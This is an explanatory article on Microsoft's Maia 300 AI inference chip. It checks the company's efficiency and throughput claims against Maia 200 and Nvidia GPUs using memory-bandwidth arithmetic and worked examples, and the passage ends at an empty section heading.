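# Maia 300: what Microsoft's performance and efficiency figures are measured against

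## What Microsoft announced in October 2026

Maia 300 is an accelerator, a chip for running AI models, that Microsoft designed for its own data centres. It is the third generation of the company's Azure Maia line and is designed for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Microsoft announced the chip on Monday, 12 October 2026, and *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the company's two headline figures the same day. Maia 300 should process 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". A full rack, or cabinet, of the new chips should produce about seven times as many tokens as a system built on the previous chip, Maia 200, which Microsoft introduced in January.

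A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Most AI models today run on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), mostly Nvidia's. Both of Microsoft's figures are ratios, so their meaning depends on which quantities Microsoft divided and what it counted in each.

### The launch

Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 at the Open Compute Project (OCP) Global Summit in San Jose, according to a Yahoo Finance report in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip As It Works To Reduce Dependence* (2026). The OCP is an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. The Official Microsoft Blog announced the plan in a post titled "Microsoft to expand Azure Maia system to multi-gigawatt deployments". Borkar and Dighe (2026) described the engineering in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, on the Azure blog; Rani Borkar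 is president of Azure hardware systems and infrastructure. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, posted about the chip on X. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, also gave the 40% figure, according to a Reuters report cited by 정 (2026) in *MS, 엔비디아 의존 줄인다⋯자체 AI 칩 '마이아 300' 공개*.

The blog title emphasizes the scale of the rollout over the chip itself, as did much of the press coverage. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) led with Microsoft's plan to make Maia the main hardware for running AI across its products from 2027, with enough chips to draw several gigawatts of electricity. Microsoft may install more than a million of them, according to *微軟計劃明年部署逾100萬顆新晶片支持內部AI服務*, a report by Hong Kong's now財經 that draws on a Reuters interview with Borkar. Microsoft has not disclosed what share of its AI work Maia will carry, and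 it has named no outside customers, as Peddie (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*.

Production deployment of Maia 300 starts in 2027, so every performance figure for it describes a system that is not yet in service. The figures could come from prototype chips, simulation or both, and nobody outside Microsoft can compare them with what customers get until racks are running real workloads.

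### The chip, the rack and the superpod

Maia 300 is a package of several smaller dies, or chiplets. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, builds the four computing chiplets on N2P, a version of its two-nanometre process. Other chiplets move data in and out of the package, and one manages power and collects telemetry. Microsoft chose a cheaper three-nanometre process for supporting parts like these, now財經 reported.

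Eight stacks of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit around the compute chiplets. They hold the model and the state of every conversation in progress. Together they store 288 GB, and the chip can read from them at 18 terabytes per second (TB/s). This read speed, called the memory bandwidth, is the most important specification for much of what follows.

Much of the rest of the design is meant to move less data, or to move it a shorter distance. The compute chiplets keep what they can in SRAM, a small, fast memory on the chip itself. When they need HBM, software can place the data in a stack close to the chiplet that will use it. The chip also supports compact number formats, including MXFP4, which uses about four bits per number, and storage formats of under three bits. In a passage that Deutscher quoted, Borkar and Dighe argued that narrower formats leave room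 for larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous sessions "within the same power envelope". That is true, but it is also a reason to be careful with any figure in tokens. A chip that stores each number in four bits reads half as many bytes as one that stores it in eight, so two systems running the same model in different formats are not doing quite the same work.

Each tray holds four accelerators and their own host processor. A rack has 24 of these trays, for a total of 96 accelerators, plus three trays for the switches that connect them. Peddie gives the rack's power draw as up to 167 kW, or about 1.7 kW per accelerator. The German hardware journalist Schilling (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300*, put the draw of the accelerator alone at 1 kW. By these figures, the 96 accelerators use roughly 96 kW of the 167, and the other 71 kW goes to host processors, switches, storage and other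 components.

The power figure for a Maia 300 depends on the power boundary, meaning what the measurement includes. An engineer can draw this boundary around the chip, the rack, or the whole data centre with its cooling plant.

What Microsoft calls a superpod joins up to 128 racks, with 12,288 accelerators in total. At 167 kW a rack, a full superpod would draw about 21 MW. Before any allowance for cooling outside the racks, a gigawatt would power about 47 superpods, or around 575,000 accelerators. A million accelerators would then need about 1.7 GW, which fits a "multi-gigawatt" plan, though at the low end.

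Data centres usually run two kinds of network for AI, a very fast one inside the rack ("scale-up") and another between racks ("scale-out"). In a Maia 300 superpod, one Ethernet-based network does both jobs. This is useful because of how a language model produces an answer.

### From prompt to answer

A language model answers in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. This keeps its arithmetic units busy, so computing power tends to limit how fast prefill runs. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

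At each decode step, the chip reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory, along with the KV cache, the stored state of each conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. The arithmetic for one token is small compared with this reading, so memory bandwidth often limits decode speed. A chip with more bandwidth will often decode faster even if its computing power hardly changes.

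Because prefill and decode have different needs, Microsoft assigns them to separate groups of accelerators and sizes each group independently. A service that handles long documents can have more hardware for prefill, and a chat service can have more for decode. After prefill, Maia 300 sends the KV cache to the decode group over the shared network. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) highlights this feature in its summary of the design.

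Two common measures of token generation speed are throughput and interactivity, and raising one tends to lower the other. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip, rack or data centre produces for all its users combined. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that a single user receives. If every user gets the same speed, throughput equals interactivity times the number of users.

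An invented example shows how much the speed each user gets can differ from the chip's total output. Suppose one Maia 300 holds 100 GB of model weights, and each conversation adds 1 GB of KV cache. With 20 users, each decode step reads the weights once and each user's cache once, 120 GB in all. At 18 TB/s that takes 6.7 milliseconds, so each user gets 150 tokens per second and the chip produces 3,000.

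With the rest of its memory filled, the chip serves 188 users. It still reads the weights only once per step, since all the users share them, but the caches bring the total read to 288 GB and the step to 16 milliseconds. Each user gets 62.5 tokens per second, and the chip produces 11,750 tokens per second in total, nearly four times as many as before.

The example ignores the limits of computing power and the network, so real numbers would be lower. With the same chip and model, adding users almost quadrupled throughput but cut the speed of each reply by more than half. A throughput claim is therefore hard to interpret without the interactivity at which the vendor measured it.

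Microsoft made much the same point in a Tech Community article about Maia 200, which described a frontier where applications occupy different positions. Interactive assistants prioritise quick responses, while large batches of summarisation or search favour throughput at a given cost. Maia 300 has to cover much of that frontier, since Microsoft intends it for long-context reasoning, chats that need quick replies, and agents that carry out multi-step tasks for users.

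### Per watt, per megawatt, per joule

Microsoft states some of its efficiency figures per watt and others per megawatt. The two look different but give the same ratio. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the seconds cancel when throughput is divided by power:

$$\frac{\text{tokens per second}}{\text{watts}} = \frac{\text{tokens}/\text{second}}{\text{joules}/\text{second}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{joule}}$$

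"Tokens per watt" is thus shorthand for tokens per second per watt, which is the number of tokens a system produces per joule. "Tokens per megawatt" is the same measure multiplied by a million. If one system produces 5 tokens per second per watt and another produces 7, they produce 5 million and 7 million tokens per second per megawatt, and the second is 40% ahead in either unit. Megawatts are probably the more natural unit for a company that plans its data centres around the power it can get.

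A system that produces 40% more tokens per megawatt uses about 29% less electricity per token (1/1.4 ≈ 0.71), not 40% less.

The unit cancels when two systems are compared per watt, but the comparison is meaningful only if power is measured at the same boundary for both. For a Maia 300 rack at a fixed throughput, dividing by the 1 kW of each accelerator gives a result 74% higher than dividing by its 1.74 kW share of the rack. That difference is larger than the 40% advantage Microsoft expects over GPUs.

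### The relative figures

Peddie gives all the main figures that compare Maia 300 with Maia 200 or with GPU systems, and calculates two more from them, a gain of about 3.5 times in throughput per chip and five times the total memory bandwidth per rack. According to Deutscher, Maia 300 has as much memory as Nvidia's flagship Rubin accelerator but about 20% less memory bandwidth. The future-tense wording in the third row of the table of main figures comes from the hardware reviewer Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*.

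| Figure | Unit | Stated baseline | Hedge | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 times | Token throughput per rack | A Maia 200 rack, with half as many accelerators | "up to"; "about" in Deutscher | Peddie, Chiappetta, Deutscher, 정 |
| More than 2.5 times | Performance per watt, with "performance" undefined | A Maia 200 rack | "more than" | Peddie |
| 40% more | Tokens per megawatt | "Leading GPU-based systems", no model named | "expects"; "estimates"; "will offer" | Peddie, Deutscher, Chiappetta |
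| 2.5 times | Memory bandwidth per accelerator | Maia 200 | None | Peddie |
| 33% more | Memory capacity per accelerator | Maia 200 | None | Peddie |
| Up to 36% more | Compute, with no number format given | Maia 200, by implication | "up to" | Peddie |
| About twice | Memory bandwidth per watt | Maia 200 | "roughly" | Peddie |

The number 2.5 appears for two unrelated quantities: how fast a single accelerator reads its memory, and how much work a whole rack does per watt.

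The table's three memory figures are ratios between published specifications, so anyone can check them. Maia 200 has 216 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 7 TB/s and a power rating of 750 W, according to the reference page *maia 200* on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. Maia 300's 288 GB is 1.33 times as much memory, which matches the 33% increase. Its 18 TB/s is 2.57 times the bandwidth, so "2.5 times" slightly understates the gain. At 1,000 W, Maia 300 provides 18 GB/s per watt, compared with about 9.3 for Maia 200. That ratio is 1.93, so "roughly twice" is fair if only the chip's power is counted.

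The compute figure is less clear. Peddie mentions it in a sentence about whole racks, but it almost certainly applies to single accelerators. A Maia 300 rack has twice as many accelerators as the older rack, so if the whole rack had only 36% more compute, each new chip would have about a third less than the old one. The number format is also missing, which matters because chips usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and a gain in one format may not carry over to another.

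The remaining figures (seven times, more than 2.5 times and 40%) cannot be worked out from a specification sheet because they depend on which model the racks run, how long the prompts are, how many users share the hardware and how fast each user's reply arrives. The baseline for the first two is known, since Microsoft makes both systems. For the 40% comparison, now財經 and 정 both noted that Microsoft had not identified the other system, and InfoQ reported that practitioners had questioned the claim. Deutscher took "leading GPU-based systems" as a likely reference to Nvidia, but that does not identify a specific product.

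The reports differ on what increased by 40%. The English reports give 40% more tokens per megawatt, now財經 gives about 40% more effective computing capacity per unit of power, and 정 gives 40% more AI throughput per unit of power. These may all be renderings of one sentence from Microsoft, but computing capacity and tokens are different things: a chip with plenty of computing capacity can still produce few tokens if its memory is slow.

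The same coverage also gives a figure of 1.7 times the tokens per watt of leading GPUs, but that applies to Maia 200, which is already running in production, and to particular features of Teams, Copilot and Cowork. For Maia 300, Microsoft "expects" the 40% in Peddie's report and "estimates" it in Deutscher's. In the Yahoo Finance text that Slashdot quoted, the chip "provides" it, although Microsoft won't have racks in production to measure for about a year.

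## Maia 200, the chip Microsoft compares it with

What Microsoft's two rack-against-rack ratios for Maia 300 mean depends on how good Maia 200 is and on what one of its racks contains.

### The chip and its peak figures

In January, Guthrie (2026) introduced the chip in *Maia 200: The AI accelerator built for inference*. TSMC makes it on a three-nanometre process, as one large die with more than 140 billion transistors. It has 216 GB of memory in six stacks of HBM3e, the generation before Maia 300's HBM4, and 272 MB of SRAM on the die. Microsoft gives its peak speed as about 10 petaflops at four-bit precision and 5 at eight-bit, where a petaflop is a million billion operations per second.

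A four-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 256 for an eight-bit number, so storing a model in four-bit form saves memory but makes its numbers coarser. Dighe and Levin (2026) argued in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* that models can stay accurate at four bits. They wrote that four-bit arithmetic on Maia 200 runs twice as fast as eight-bit and eight times as fast as 16-bit.

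These speeds are peak specifications, which come from multiplication and not from running a model. The chip does its matrix arithmetic in units called tiles. In a technical paper from Microsoft, Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026), in *Maia 200*, explained that one tile can perform 65,536 four-bit multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Each step counts as two operations. Thirty-six tiles running at 2.15 GHz would then give

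$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 36 \times 2.15 \times 10^{9} \approx 10{,}145 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, which matches Microsoft's published 10,145 teraflops to the last digit. (The 2.15 GHz is an inference from that match.) For their matrix tests, Xu and colleagues ran 36 tiles at 2 GHz, so the chip they measured had a ceiling about 7% below the advertised one.

The 750 W power rating is uncertain. heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists an estimated 880 W for Maia 200 and says it is unclear whether the power figure covers the memory and the 28 Ethernet ports. If 880 W is closer to what the whole package draws, the chip does about 15% less work per watt than its rating suggests. Actual draw also depends on the job. According to Xu and colleagues, Microsoft can lower the compute clock on chips that only generate tokens while keeping the memory clock high.

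### What a rack holds

Microsoft does not say in its launch posts how many accelerators a Maia 200 rack holds, but the network design suggests 48. In the largest cluster that Xu and colleagues describe, each first-tier switch serves 48 accelerators in 12 trays of four, and 128 such groups make up the cluster's 6,144 accelerators. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip-design conference, describes a Microsoft slide with 128 racks and about 6,000 chips, and places the first-tier switches inside the racks. That also gives 48 per rack, half the 96 in a Maia 300 rack.

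Neither Xu and colleagues nor ServeTheHome give the rack's power draw. At 750 W each, the accelerators alone would use 36 kW. In a Maia 300 rack, accelerators account for roughly 96 of the 167 kW. If the proportion were the same here, the whole rack would draw about 63 kW. This is only a rough guess, because the cooling may differ. Maia 200 needs liquid cooling, and in air-cooled buildings Microsoft pairs it with a heat exchanger that also draws power. Someone calculating performance per watt could count that power as part of the rack's or the building's.

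The four accelerators in a tray connect directly, without a switch. Of each accelerator's 28 network links, 20 go to its three neighbours and eight go to the switches, so a model spread across several trays has less than a third of the network bandwidth for traffic between them. Rivals build larger groups. *Microsoft Maia 200* (xpu.pub, 2026) notes that Nvidia connects 72 GPUs through switches at its lowest tier and Google connects 64 of its TPUs directly to one another.

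Whether a model fits in a tray can depend on its number format. Xu and colleagues say that Microsoft optimised the chip mainly for models with around a trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights of such a model take 500 GB and fit in a tray's 864 GB, but at eight bits they take 1,000 GB and don't fit. One chip has room for about 430 billion parameters at four bits, with no memory left for conversations. A single Maia 200 therefore cannot run a trillion-parameter model, although Microsoft claimed in a short launch summary that one chip can "effortlessly run today's largest AI models".

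### The January claims

Guthrie compared Maia 200 with two chips that rival cloud companies had designed for themselves. He credited it with three times the four-bit performance of Amazon's Trainium 3, and with eight-bit performance above that of Google's seventh-generation TPU. Shrout (2026), in *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon*, a sponsored analyst paper, put the published specifications side by side:

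| Peak specification | Maia 200 | Trainium 3 | TPU v7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-bit, teraflops | 10,145 | 2,517 | 4,614 |
| Eight-bit, teraflops | 5,072 | 2,517 | 4,614 |
| 16-bit, teraflops | 1,268 | 671 | 2,307 |
| Memory, GB | 216 | 144 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

By these numbers, Maia 200 has four times the four-bit peak of Trainium 3, more than the "three times" Guthrie gave. But Trainium 3 runs four-bit arithmetic no faster than eight-bit, and at eight bits Maia 200's peak is only twice as high. heise online also found the comparison imprecise because Amazon aims Trainium 3 mainly at training.

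Maia 200's peak eight-bit throughput is 10% higher than that of Google's TPU, but the TPU has 1.8 times the peak 16-bit throughput and about 6% more memory bandwidth. If memory bandwidth limits decode, the TPU should be slightly faster at it, based on these specifications.

Waters (2026) noted in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 Inference Chip to Cut AI Serving Costs* that Microsoft's post did not provide full test configurations for these claims. Judging by the numbers, the claims appear to compare peak specifications, in which case there would be no test configurations to provide. Shrout pointed out that such specifications don't show, among other things, sustained throughput on popular models or the total cost of each token in production. The launch material also lacked a hard comparison with Nvidia's GPUs, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud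 AI Independence*.

Microsoft's other January claim was about cost, and its wording varied. Guthrie's post promised 30% better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today". Nadella's post, which appears in The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure*, used "current systems" as the baseline. In a promotional video quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft looks to drive down AI infra costs with Maia 200*, Guthrie called Maia "30 percent cheaper than any other AI silicon on the market today". By August, Xu and colleagues were citing internal data that "suggests" savings of 30% in total cost and 15% in energy against any other accelerator in Microsoft's fleet.

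These claims differ. A 30% improvement in performance per dollar reduces the cost of the same work by 23% (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77), while reducing that cost by 30% requires a 43% improvement (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The baseline also changes from the newest hardware Microsoft owned to everything on the market. Microsoft's fleet includes accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, so the "latest generation hardware" was probably a recent Nvidia GPU, but Guthrie did not name one.

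### Measured output

In the August paper, Xu and colleagues timed the chip on 6,143 matrix multiplications of sizes that occur in inference. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, the chip reached up to 99.7% of its peak at 16 bits and 96% at eight bits. It reached at most 51% of its peak bandwidth at 16 bits and 56% at eight bits when memory was the bottleneck, which they attribute to the small size of the matrices. Decode is usually limited by memory, so the arithmetic results are a poor guide to how fast the chip generates text.

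The paper also reports that the system produced 2,434 tokens per second when running Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 16,384 tokens already in the conversation. Xu and colleagues say this is more than 70% of the estimated maximum.

This number is hard to reconcile with the chip's memory bandwidth. According to the paper, the weights take about 14.1 GB and the KV cache 0.94 GB, both at 16 bits. Reading all of it once per token at 7 TB/s allows at most 464 tokens per second for one conversation, and the reported rate is five times higher. Storing everything at four bits would raise the limit to only about 1,860, so a shorter number format alone can't explain the difference.

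The most likely explanations are that each read of the weights served several conversations or that several chips worked together. Xu and colleagues mention neither, and describe one chip generating one token after another. Either would be a normal way to run a model, but 2,434 tokens per second for one user is very different from the same total shared among ten. The paper also doesn't report power use for the run, so tokens per watt can't be calculated from it.

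### In service

Maia 200 was already running in a Microsoft data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, when Guthrie announced it, and a site near Phoenix, Arizona, was next. He said Microsoft planned to use it to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models in its Foundry and 365 Copilot services, and to generate synthetic training data. ServeTheHome wrote during Hot Chips that Microsoft was still "preparing to deploy" the chip, but Xu and colleagues described it as in production, with some clusters smaller than the 6,144-chip maximum. Guthrie did not say how many chips there were, and it is hard to tell from the sites and services he listed how much of Microsoft's work the chips handle.

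In October, Nadella said that Maia 200 was delivering "up to 1.7x more tokens per watt" in production in Teams and Copilot. Read literally, "1.7x more" means 2.7 times as many, but the press took it as 1.7 times. As with the 40% figure, Microsoft did not name the "leading" GPUs used for comparison. They may be the GPUs that ran the same features before, since Microsoft would already have had that data, and some of those could be a generation or two old. "Leading" suggests newer GPUs, but it could refer to sales or installed numbers rather than efficiency.

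The 1.7 figure is also higher than the 15% energy saving in the August paper implies. Using 15% less energy for the same work means doing about 1.18 times as much work per joule. At 1.7 times the tokens per watt, the energy saving per token would be 41%.

Both figures could still be right. "Up to" means the best result among the features Microsoft chose, whereas the 15% appears to be a general figure against every other accelerator in the fleet, including the most efficient. Microsoft's programmers may also have improved the software between August and October, or the two calculations may have included power used by different equipment. The 15% seems the safer estimate of what Maia 200 typically saves, though it too comes from unpublished data.

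### How demanding a baseline it is

When it launched, Maia 200 was a less capable chip than the best GPU on sale. In January, Tom's Hardware compared it with Nvidia's B300, which has a four-bit peak of 15 petaflops, 288 GB of memory, 8 TB/s of bandwidth and a power rating of 1,400 W. Maia 200 has about two-thirds of that peak, three-quarters of the memory and seven-eighths of the bandwidth.

Maia 200 does this on little more than half the power, though. Per watt of rated chip power, it can read 9.3 GB/s from memory, 1.6 times the B300's 5.7 GB/s. At heise online's 880 W, the factor would be 1.4. Nadella's 1.7 is therefore plausible even against a recent Nvidia GPU, provided that memory bandwidth limits the work and the comparison counts only chip power.

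Maia 200 is a fairly easy baseline to beat per rack, but a harder one per watt. The 48 accelerators in a Maia 200 rack have 336 TB/s of combined memory bandwidth, while 72 B300s, the number Nvidia connects in one group, have 576 TB/s. A new Microsoft rack could therefore beat the old one by a wide margin just by matching what Nvidia already sold.

The baseline is also ageing. In March 2026, two months after Maia 200's launch, Microsoft started up its first system with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, according to a headline in Converge Digest. Rubin's memory is roughly three times as fast as Maia 200's. When Maia 300 enters service in 2027, Microsoft's practical alternative for a new data centre will be Rubin or something newer rather than more Maia 200s.

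Maia 200's performance in a comparison also depends on the reply speed the test requires. Xu and colleagues give typical service limits of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token, or 33 to 50 tokens per second for each user. Reading all 216 GB of Maia 200's memory takes 31 milliseconds, just over the looser limit. At 20 milliseconds, the chip can read only 140 GB per step. With 100 GB of weights and 1 GB per conversation, as in the earlier invented example, it could serve 116 users with no time limit but only 40 at 20 milliseconds. Maia 300 can read its entire 288 GB in 16 milliseconds, so it could use all its memory within the same limit. Maia 200 would therefore be much easier to beat under a strict time limit than under a relaxed one.

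## Seven times the throughput of a Maia 200 rack

Microsoft's claim concerns whole racks. In Chiappetta's wording, a full configuration of 96 Maia 300 accelerators should deliver "up to 7x the rack-scale token throughput of Maia 200". The headline in the Austrian newspaper Heute, *Microsoft-Chip Maia 300 schafft 7-fachen KI-Durchsatz* (2026), translates as "Microsoft chip Maia 300 achieves seven-fold AI throughput". It omits "up to" and the rack, and puts a forecast for 2027 in the present tense. The photo caption on the same page keeps "up to" and "per rack".

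The shorter version reads as a claim about the chip, and it overstates the chip's gain by a factor of two. A Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack, so seven times the throughput per rack is about 3.5 times per accelerator, as Peddie calculated. Denser racks help Microsoft by saving floor space and keeping more accelerators on short, fast links, but they don't make each chip faster.

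The 3.5-fold gain is still large for one generation, given that Microsoft puts the increase in computing power at no more than 36%. The memory probably explains most of the gain.

### Why decode is limited by memory

At each step, an accelerator reads data and does arithmetic on it, and the slower of the two determines how long the step takes. Engineers compare them by counting how many operations a job needs for each byte it reads. Xu and colleagues put the balance point for Maia 200 at 674 operations per byte with eight-bit numbers. Jobs below that point leave the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

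Decode for a single user does far too few operations per byte to reach the chip's computing limit. An eight-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per byte. *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) finds that, for older models, operations per byte rise in proportion to the number of users sharing each read of the weights, until the chip reaches its limit. On Maia 200, reaching that limit would take about 337 users.

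The KV cache doesn't benefit from this sharing, since every conversation has its own. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which Xu and colleagues ran, seven attention heads use each cached number. That makes 14 operations per two-byte number, or seven per byte, far below the balance point of 169 for 16-bit arithmetic. Adding users increases cache reads and the arithmetic on them in the same proportion, so memory bandwidth remains the limit on this step however many users there are.

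Most recent models also use mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sets of weights, called experts. If an expert handles one token in 32, the chip needs 32 times as many users to use that expert's weights as well as it would use an older model's. This is another reason decode is short of bandwidth rather than arithmetic.

In prefill, by contrast, the chip can use each eight-bit weight 10,000 times per read if the prompt has 10,000 tokens. That is 20,000 operations per byte, or about 30 times the balance point.

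### How far memory accounts for the gain

Each Maia 300 has 2.57 times the memory bandwidth of a Maia 200 (18 TB/s against 7 TB/s), so a rack with twice the accelerators has 5.14 times as much. This leaves a factor of 1.36 in the sevenfold throughput increase unexplained.

Since Microsoft's figure for the gain in compute is "up to 36%", it is tempting to multiply everything together:

$$2 \times 2.57 \times 1.36 = 6.99$$

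The product is almost exactly seven, but improvements in reading and arithmetic speed don't multiply. If the chip does both at once and reading takes longer, faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the step. If it does them in turn, both improvements help, but the overall gain falls between 1.36 and 2.57. The gain can't exceed 2.57 in either case.

Memory capacity is a better candidate for the missing factor. In the Nvidia blog post *More Performance From Every Byte*, Elmeleegy (2026) describes model weights and KV cache as competing for limited space in HBM. The model can't run without its weights, so only the remaining space can hold the KV cache for conversations. A chip with a third more memory can therefore have much more than a third more room for conversations.

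A simple formula shows the size of this effect. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Microsoft's test. Suppose an accelerator has memory capacity $C$ and bandwidth $B$. Its share of the model's weights takes up $W$, and each conversation adds a KV cache of size $K$. If conversations fill all the remaining space, their number is

$$n = \frac{C - W}{K}$$

In each decode step, the accelerator reads the weights once and every cache once. Since the memory is full, it reads all of it, which takes

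$$t = \frac{W + nK}{B} = \frac{C}{B}$$

Each conversation gains one token per step, so throughput is the number of conversations divided by the time per step:

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{n}{t} = \frac{B}{K}\left(1 - \frac{W}{C}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the share of memory that holds conversations. To compare the two chips on the same model, with conversations of the same length, one throughput is divided by the other and $K$ cancels:

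$$\frac{\text{Maia 300}}{\text{Maia 200}} = \frac{18}{7} \times \frac{1 - W/288}{1 - W/216}$$

If the weights take up 100 GB per accelerator, they leave 188 of the 288 GB on Maia 300 for conversations, or 65%, and 116 of the 216 GB on Maia 200, or 54%. Dividing the first share by the second (0.653 by 0.537) gives 1.22, and multiplying that by 2.57 gives 3.13. The table repeats this calculation for other weight sizes, assuming 1 GB of cache per conversation.

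| Weights per accelerator | Maia 200, tokens per second | Maia 300, tokens per second | Gain per accelerator | Gain per rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 7,000 | 18,000 | 2.57 | 5.1 |
| 50 GB | 5,380 | 14,875 | 2.77 | 5.5 |
| 100 GB | 3,759 | 11,750 | 3.13 | 6.3 |
| 130 GB | 2,787 | 9,875 | 3.54 | 7.1 |
| 150 GB | 2,139 | 8,625 | 4.03 | 8.1 |

When the model's weights take up a negligible amount of memory, Maia 300's extra capacity doesn't increase throughput. It can hold a third more conversations, but it then has to read a third more data in every step, which cancels the gain. As the weights grow, Maia 200 runs short of memory for conversations sooner, so the throughput ratio rises. It reaches 3.5 when the weights take about 128 GB per accelerator.

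That amount is realistic, since the trillion-parameter models that Maia 200 is meant for take up 125 GB per accelerator when stored at four bits across a tray of four. The formula then gives a gain of 3.45, or 6.9 per rack.

So memory alone could account for the sevenfold claim, without faster arithmetic or better software. This makes the figure plausible for this hardware, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft ran such a test. The formula can give almost any ratio above 2.57, depending on the size of the model.

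### What the formula leaves out

The table's most important omission is reply speed. With their memory full, Maia 200 gives each user 32 tokens per second and Maia 300 gives 62.5, so the table compares a slower service with a faster one.

If users must get a token every 20 milliseconds, Maia 200 can serve only 40 conversations in the 100 GB example, and its throughput falls to 2,000 tokens per second. Maia 300 already meets the limit, so its throughput stays at 11,750 tokens per second. That is 5.9 times Maia 200's throughput per accelerator and almost 12 times per rack.

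If Maia 200 had to match Maia 300's 62.5 tokens per second, it could serve only 12 conversations at once. Maia 300's throughput gain would then be 15.7 times per accelerator and 31 times per rack, with the same chips and model as in the 6.3 case. Throughput ratios between chips are very sensitive to the choice of token speed.

The formula also assumes that arithmetic never becomes the bottleneck, which holds in the 100 GB example. If those weights are four-bit numbers, each accelerator holds 200 billion parameters and performs about 400 billion operations per token, assuming the model doesn't use a mixture of experts. A chip with 36% more compute than Maia 200 would need about 5 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token in each of 188 conversations, well under the 16 milliseconds it spends reading from memory.

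If each conversation were a tenth as large, ten times as many would fit in memory. Maia 300 would then need about 55 milliseconds per step for arithmetic and still 16 milliseconds for reading memory. Both accelerators would be limited by arithmetic, and Maia 300's throughput would fall to 1.36 times Maia 200's per accelerator, or 2.7 times per rack. A mixture-of-experts model would do less arithmetic per token, so it would reach this limit at a larger number of conversations.

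Caches that small are no longer unusual. Qwen 2.5 7B takes 0.94 GB to store 16,384 tokens at 16 bits per number. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model from September, needs 0.89 GB for a million tokens. That is about 60 times as much text in roughly the same memory. The size of the cache cancels out of the formula, but it helps determine whether the formula applies.

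The comparison also assumes that both chips achieve the same share of their peak bandwidth. In memory-limited matrix tests, Maia 200 reached at most 56% of its peak. If Maia 300 reached 76% in comparable work, the gain would rise from 2.57 to 3.5 without any contribution from capacity. Microsoft has published no equivalent test for Maia 300, so its share could equally be lower than Maia 200's.

Network traffic is missing too. Accelerators that share a model exchange intermediate results at every layer, and a chip with faster memory spends a larger share of its time on these exchanges unless the network also improves.

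### Other possible contributors

Compute matters for the parts of decode that memory doesn't limit. Peddie reports that Maia 300 has new vector instructions for softmax, a step in the attention calculation, and for converting numbers between formats. These steps can delay the matrix arithmetic, so speeding them up may help more than one would expect from the 36%. But the speedup would mostly bring the chip closer to its memory limit, and the formula is already based on the chip reaching that limit.

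Number formats could make a larger difference. MXFP4 uses four bits per number, plus an eight-bit scale shared by each group of 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. Maia 200 already handles this kind of format, so MXFP4 can explain little of the gain unless Microsoft ran Maia 200 with more bits per number. Peddie calls the version on Maia 300 "enhanced" but doesn't say how it differs.

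The storage formats of under three bits are a more plausible source of the gain. The chip can store numbers in these formats and widen them in hardware before doing arithmetic. If Maia 300 stored a conversation at three bits per number and Maia 200 at four, the cache would shrink by a quarter. With negligible weights, the gain per accelerator would then be 3.43, close to the full 3.5. Microsoft would need to show that the model's answers stayed as good with such coarse numbers.

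Data placement affects how much of the bandwidth the chip can use. Maia 300 avoids a penalty of its four-chiplet layout by keeping data in a nearby memory stack, which Deutscher describes as faster to reach. It is harder to tell whether good placement also makes the chip more efficient than the older single-die design.

The number of closely linked accelerators may matter most. Maia 200's direct links reach only the four accelerators in a tray. Maia 300 links pairs of accelerators directly and connects all 96 in the rack through switches. Peddie writes that Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism inside a rack. This technique splits individual matrices among accelerators and needs constant communication.

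A larger group can share one copy of the weights where smaller groups each need their own. Nvidia (2026) lists redundant weight copies among the things that use up scarce HBM. For a 500 GB model, the formula gives very different results depending on how Microsoft spread it:

| One copy of the weights per... | Gain per accelerator | Gain per rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tray on both systems | 3.45 | 6.9 |
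| Rack on both systems | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| Tray on Maia 200, rack on Maia 300 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

The last row favours Maia 300 most, and Maia 300's better network gives Microsoft a reason to spread each model over more accelerators. The actual gain would be lower than 12, because spreading a model over 96 accelerators creates traffic that the formula ignores. The middle row could be the fairest comparison of the chips themselves, if Maia 200's network can support that arrangement at a useful speed.

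### Why the gains don't multiply

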